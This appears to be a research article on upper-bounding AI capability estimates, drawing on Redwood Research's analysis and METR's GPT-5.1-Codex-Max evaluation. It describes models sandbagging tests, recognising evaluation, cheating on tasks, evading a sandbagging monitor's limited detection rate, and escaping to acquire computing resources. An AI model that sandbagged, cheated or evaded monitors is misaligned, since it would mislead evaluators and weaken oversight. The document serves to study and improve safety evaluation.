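An evaluator who can't estimate how far a model's score on an unusual task falls below what it can do could instead test the model on tasks of similar difficulty that its developer trained it for. The evaluator would then assume that better elicitation could raise performance on the unusual task to the model's level on the trained tasks at most. A participant in the dispute over an AI overhang proposed this approach.

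This ceiling is reasonable because the developer has probably put far more effort into the trained tasks than an attacker could put into the unusual one. If the model still fails more than half of the trained tasks, it would be surprising if a few weeks of work on a scaffold got better results on equally difficult tasks that the model has hardly practised. The evaluator also doesn't need to know how much of the gap between the two scores comes from missing skill, because the ceiling applies either way.

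In the example, suppose the model scores 44% on 400 well-trained tasks that seem as hard as the unusual ones. With the small shortfall of 1.3 ± 1.0 points, the upper bound is 49.7%. The evaluator can then rule out a score of 50% on the unusual tasks, which the direct estimate's bound of about 70% did not allow. But this assumes the two sets are exactly equal in difficulty. If the match is uncertain by 5 points, the bound rises to about 55% and the evaluator can no longer rule out 50%.

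Matching tasks by difficulty is hard because tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for a model. METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer use than for software, which shows how large the mismatch can be. The ceiling still holds in that case because the models did worse on the less familiar work. It fails when the unusual task is easier for a model than the trained ones.

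In an example from Redwood Research, a model might recognise who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of its posts, which a hurried human tester probably couldn't do. If that work takes a person a week, a ceiling based on week-long software projects could be far too low for the model.

The ceiling will also be too low if the evaluator under-elicits the trained tasks. Scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, so even a familiar benchmark needs an allowance for under-elicitation. Tests that reject correct solutions also lower the ceiling. Once a model scores 95% on trained tasks, the ceiling rules out only scores above 95%.

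Another objection is that the ceiling may not account for failures nobody has thought of. If something lowers the model's performance on both sets of tasks, the ceiling will be too low, and comparing the two scores won't reveal the error. Elicitation methods might also gradually become less effective as models improve, without any single failure that an evaluator would notice. A rough ceiling may be enough to decide which tests to run next, but it is weak support for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

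### What any upper bound assumes

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions behind these bounds. An evaluator first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a similar or easier test, elicits the best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the risk. An upper bound on the test score therefore gives an upper bound on the risk only if the extrapolation holds.

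The evaluator also has to say whose efforts the bound covers. For people who might misuse the model, Redwood compares their labour and skill with the test team's. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than any likely group of lone terrorists, and it can read the same published research on scaffolding. This comparison is fairly simple as long as the model and the way people use it stay the same.

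Redwood finds it harder to bound what the model might do on its own if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. The evaluator has to list reasons why the model might underperform in the test, then argue that training removed each one or that it is unlikely. Redwood lists three: deliberate sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people when another strategy would work better.

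Training will probably remove an aversion to harm if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. A model that sandbags only on the most important tests may never do so in training, so the developer has to fine-tune it on similar dangerous tasks. This works only if:

- the model also underperforms on the fine-tuning tasks
- the training signal penalises the underperformance
- training then removes it from the final test as well.

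Redwood illustrates the first condition with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never fine-tuned on it. A random split is much more reassuring when there are hundreds of tasks and the problem affects many of them, but an evaluator may have only ten tasks for unusual, long-running work.

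Ability on long tasks may also be hard to elicit. A model might learn to keep improving over a month by practising over a few days. If the developer can't train it on month-long runs, fine-tuning might not elicit that ability, even though the model has it.

Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect, because a safety margin can absorb some underperformance. Evaluators can test their methods on password-locked models, but Redwood points out that a model might also sandbag that test, and that nobody can check whether a method recovers an ability that no one has yet been able to observe.

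Some of these assumptions go out of date. When Redwood Research wrote this analysis, it thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a model trained to follow instructions would be enough. In a later article about alignment assessments, Redwood argues that tests of models' ability to act covertly seem weak, because the models probably recognise that they are being tested and could plausibly sandbag. It also thinks that evaluators may be under-eliciting the models.

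### METR's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined whether, within six months, OpenAI might develop a model that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or one that could acquire and defend its own computing resources. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon on software tasks and treated the result as a rough upper bound on what that model could do in the real world.

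| How METR measured it | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m | 75m to 5h 50m |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3h 28m | Not reported |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3h 50m | Upper end about 10h |
| Both changes | About 5h 15m | 2h to 17.4h |
| In OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1h | Not reported |

Every estimate above the main one falls within the main estimate's confidence interval, so sampling error was large compared with these corrections. METR notes that much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so it affects different models in the same way. METR was more confident that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5, whose horizon was 2h 17m, than that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's own horizon was close to 2h 42m.

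The token budget probably did not limit the score much. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. The score improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

The result in Codex is more surprising, because Codex is OpenAI's own coding product and the model was designed for it. An evaluator who used only Codex would have reported an estimate less than 40% of METR's main one. METR could not run exactly the same tasks in Codex and its own scaffold, and suspected that Codex suits a different way of working. A simple scaffold that condensed the earlier part of long runs also seemed to do worse than METR's own.

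Three months later, METR compared scaffolds more carefully, using GPT-5, and found no significant difference. It also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A similar fault might have lowered the earlier Codex result, though METR doesn't say it did. Either way, using the developer's product doesn't guarantee good elicitation, even when the model and the tasks are close to that product's purpose.

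METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to "drastically improve performance", and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's results. METR did not verify these statements independently. Even if they are all true, OpenAI could have withheld a technique that gave a smaller but still useful improvement.

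METR had little time for the evaluation, which took two weeks. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model METR had been testing. METR reran its main tests and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's private reasoning and found no sign of it. Only 31 of these came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR's monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it was equally good at catching real ones, finding none in 31 runs is still compatible with sandbagging in about 12% of them.

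#### The six-month ceiling

METR then estimated how fast OpenAI's models might improve. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting horizons, and assumed OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons reached 13h 25m by April 2026. METR believed most versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for a model to cause a catastrophe in either of the two ways it studied.

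The projected ceiling is 2.3 times the upper end of the main estimate's confidence interval. If we apply the same factor to the interval with both corrections, the ceiling becomes

17.4 × 2.3 ≈ 40 hours

which is well above 20. This is a very cautious assumption, because METR reviewed the cheating runs and considered them genuine cheating. Removing only the seven faulty tasks would raise the ceiling by about 28%, to 17 hours. So METR's conclusion survives its correction for faulty tasks, but the 20-hour limit might not hold if the model could have done honestly everything it cheated on.

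A time horizon also implies some success on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (h ÷ H)ᵇ]

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person h hours, H is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about half an hour, which gives b ≈ 0.82. With H at 2.7 hours, the chance of success on a 20-hour task is about 16%. With H at 17.4 hours, it is about 47%.

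METR also tried two real tasks that it thought would take a person more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text adventure game. The final model and an earlier version failed all ten attempts between them, though one attempt at the stargazing program made notable progress. Ten failures would happen about one time in six if the chance of success were 16%, but only about one time in 570 if it were 47%, so these results are some evidence against the highest estimates. But ten attempts at two tasks are weak evidence about other 20-hour tasks.

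Later results don't clearly show whether the ceiling held, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it treated cheating.

### Do failures in messy settings show low risk?

METR's bound relies on agents doing worse in the real world than on software benchmarks. As evidence, METR says that agents could solve many difficult coding tasks that take people an hour, yet made disastrous mistakes when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. In METR's early-2025 study, AI tools sped up experienced open-source developers little or not at all, even though models had time horizons of about an hour.

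Newer productivity results are less discouraging. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) reports that METR's later data suggested an 18% speed-up for developers who returned from the first study and 4% for new recruits. METR considers these data weak, and the confidence intervals are wide. The results also come from people working with a tool, so they depend on how well people use it and how long they spend checking its work.

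METR's observations don't show whether the models lacked an ability in these settings or nobody had elicited it well. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes its model made while running a shop to inadequate scaffolding, which suggests that at least some of the failures were elicitation error. The failures would be better evidence of low risk if the agent had still failed after someone spent several weeks improving its tools and instructions.

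How much this matters depends on the threat. If the concern is a model that escapes and gets no help from people, its performance without a carefully built scaffold is quite relevant. But a capable model may build its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did in one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, and criminals might help it. For automated AI research, OpenAI's own staff would do the elicitation with far more resources than an office running a vending machine, so failures in that office are weak evidence about what OpenAI could achieve with the model.

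METR has a better argument about AI research that doesn't rely on these failures. It thinks that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting an agent's code in detail would take more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. If review takes a share r of that time, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ r, even if the agent writes its code instantly. That limit is ten when r is 10%. Better elicitation could raise the speed-up above ten only by making most of the reviewing unnecessary.

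### What to include in a report

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge how much confidence a score supports:

1. **Effort assumed.** Whose use of the model does the estimate cover, and what scaffold, token budget, staff time and fine-tuning does it allow? METR (2026) distinguishes a score at a fixed level of spending from one at a "practical plateau", where further spending brings little improvement. The report should say which one it gives.
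2. **Closeness rating.** How does the task compare with the developer's training on each of the five features, and is the rating based on the developer's answers or on guesswork?
3. **Checks run.** What happened when the evaluators changed the token budget or scaffold, and how many failed and passed runs did they review?
4. **Upper bound.** What is the highest plausible score under the stated effort, how did the evaluators estimate the remaining shortfall, and is the bound below the danger threshold?
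5. **Expiry date.** When should the evaluators repeat the test, and what would make them repeat it sooner?

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, asked for work on several of these points in a call for proposals. It wanted evaluations to give reliable upper bounds "within available budgets" and asked how to measure the human effort in elicitation. It also asked which advances in fine-tuning or scaffolding should trigger a new evaluation of a model already in use.

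One simple way to set the expiry date is to divide the safety margin by the expected rate of improvement:

time until expiry = (T − U) ÷ r

Here r is the number of points that better elicitation might add each month. In the example with the small shortfall, the margin is 50 − 45.7 = 4.3 points. If r is 1, the bound holds for about four months. A new scaffold or the release of the model's weights could shorten that time.

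For a familiar task, an evaluator might write:

> On 1 October 2026, the model repaired 40% of 400 bugs in private AI research code. We rate the task close to the developer's training on all five features, based partly on the developer's written answers. Our estimate is for a skilled user with ordinary access, a command-line scaffold and 10 million tokens per attempt, but no fine-tuning. The score had levelled off by 5 million tokens, and a second scaffold made no significant difference. We reviewed 50 failed and 50 passed runs, and corrected the errors we found. We estimate a remaining shortfall of 1.3 ± 1.0 points. Our 95% upper bound is 46%, so we rule out this user reaching the 50% threshold. This conclusion expires on 1 February 2027, or earlier if a new scaffold raises the score by more than 2 points.

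For an unusual task with the same score, the wording should be more cautious:

> On 1 October 2026, the model reached its profit target in 40% of 400 simulated shops. We guess that the task is far from the developer's training in kind of work, length and role, and moderately far in tools and automatic checking. Our estimate is for a skilled user with ordinary access and 100 million tokens per attempt, but no fine-tuning. We tried one scaffold, and the score was still rising at the token limit. We reviewed 50 failed and 50 passed runs. We think better elicitation could add 12 ± 11 points, but we have not measured this. Our 95% upper bound is about 70%, so we do not rule out that the model could reach the 50% threshold. We will retest the model with a second scaffold and a higher token limit by 1 January 2027.

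METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes much of this information:

| Item | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Effort assumed | The scaffolds, the token budget and the two-week schedule, but not the staff time spent on elicitation |
| Closeness rating | No rating, although METR says that SWE-bench Verified probably resembles the training tasks and that real settings are messier |
| Checks run | Token budget, two other scaffolds, failed runs, cheating and sandbagging |
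| Upper bound | 13h 25m by April 2026, and probably under 20 hours, but no exact horizon at which a model would become dangerous |
| Expiry date | Six months, if there is no unusual breakthrough or large increase in computing power |

Developers' own reports have tended to be weaker on the first item. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but none gave a well-developed list of elicitation conditions. Without such a list, a reader can't tell which users or attackers a score represents.

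*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. Some models appear to perform well on these evaluations, so companies need to state what score would be dangerous and why their model is below it. The article also argues that the companies under-elicit their models and share too little for outsiders to judge how badly.

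Redwood Research similarly thinks that more recent system cards and risk reports overstate how reliable their alignment assessments are. It says that METR, in its first Frontier Risk Report, broadly agrees with the companies that the assessments are reliable, but expresses more uncertainty and includes a section on why the evidence might be misleading.
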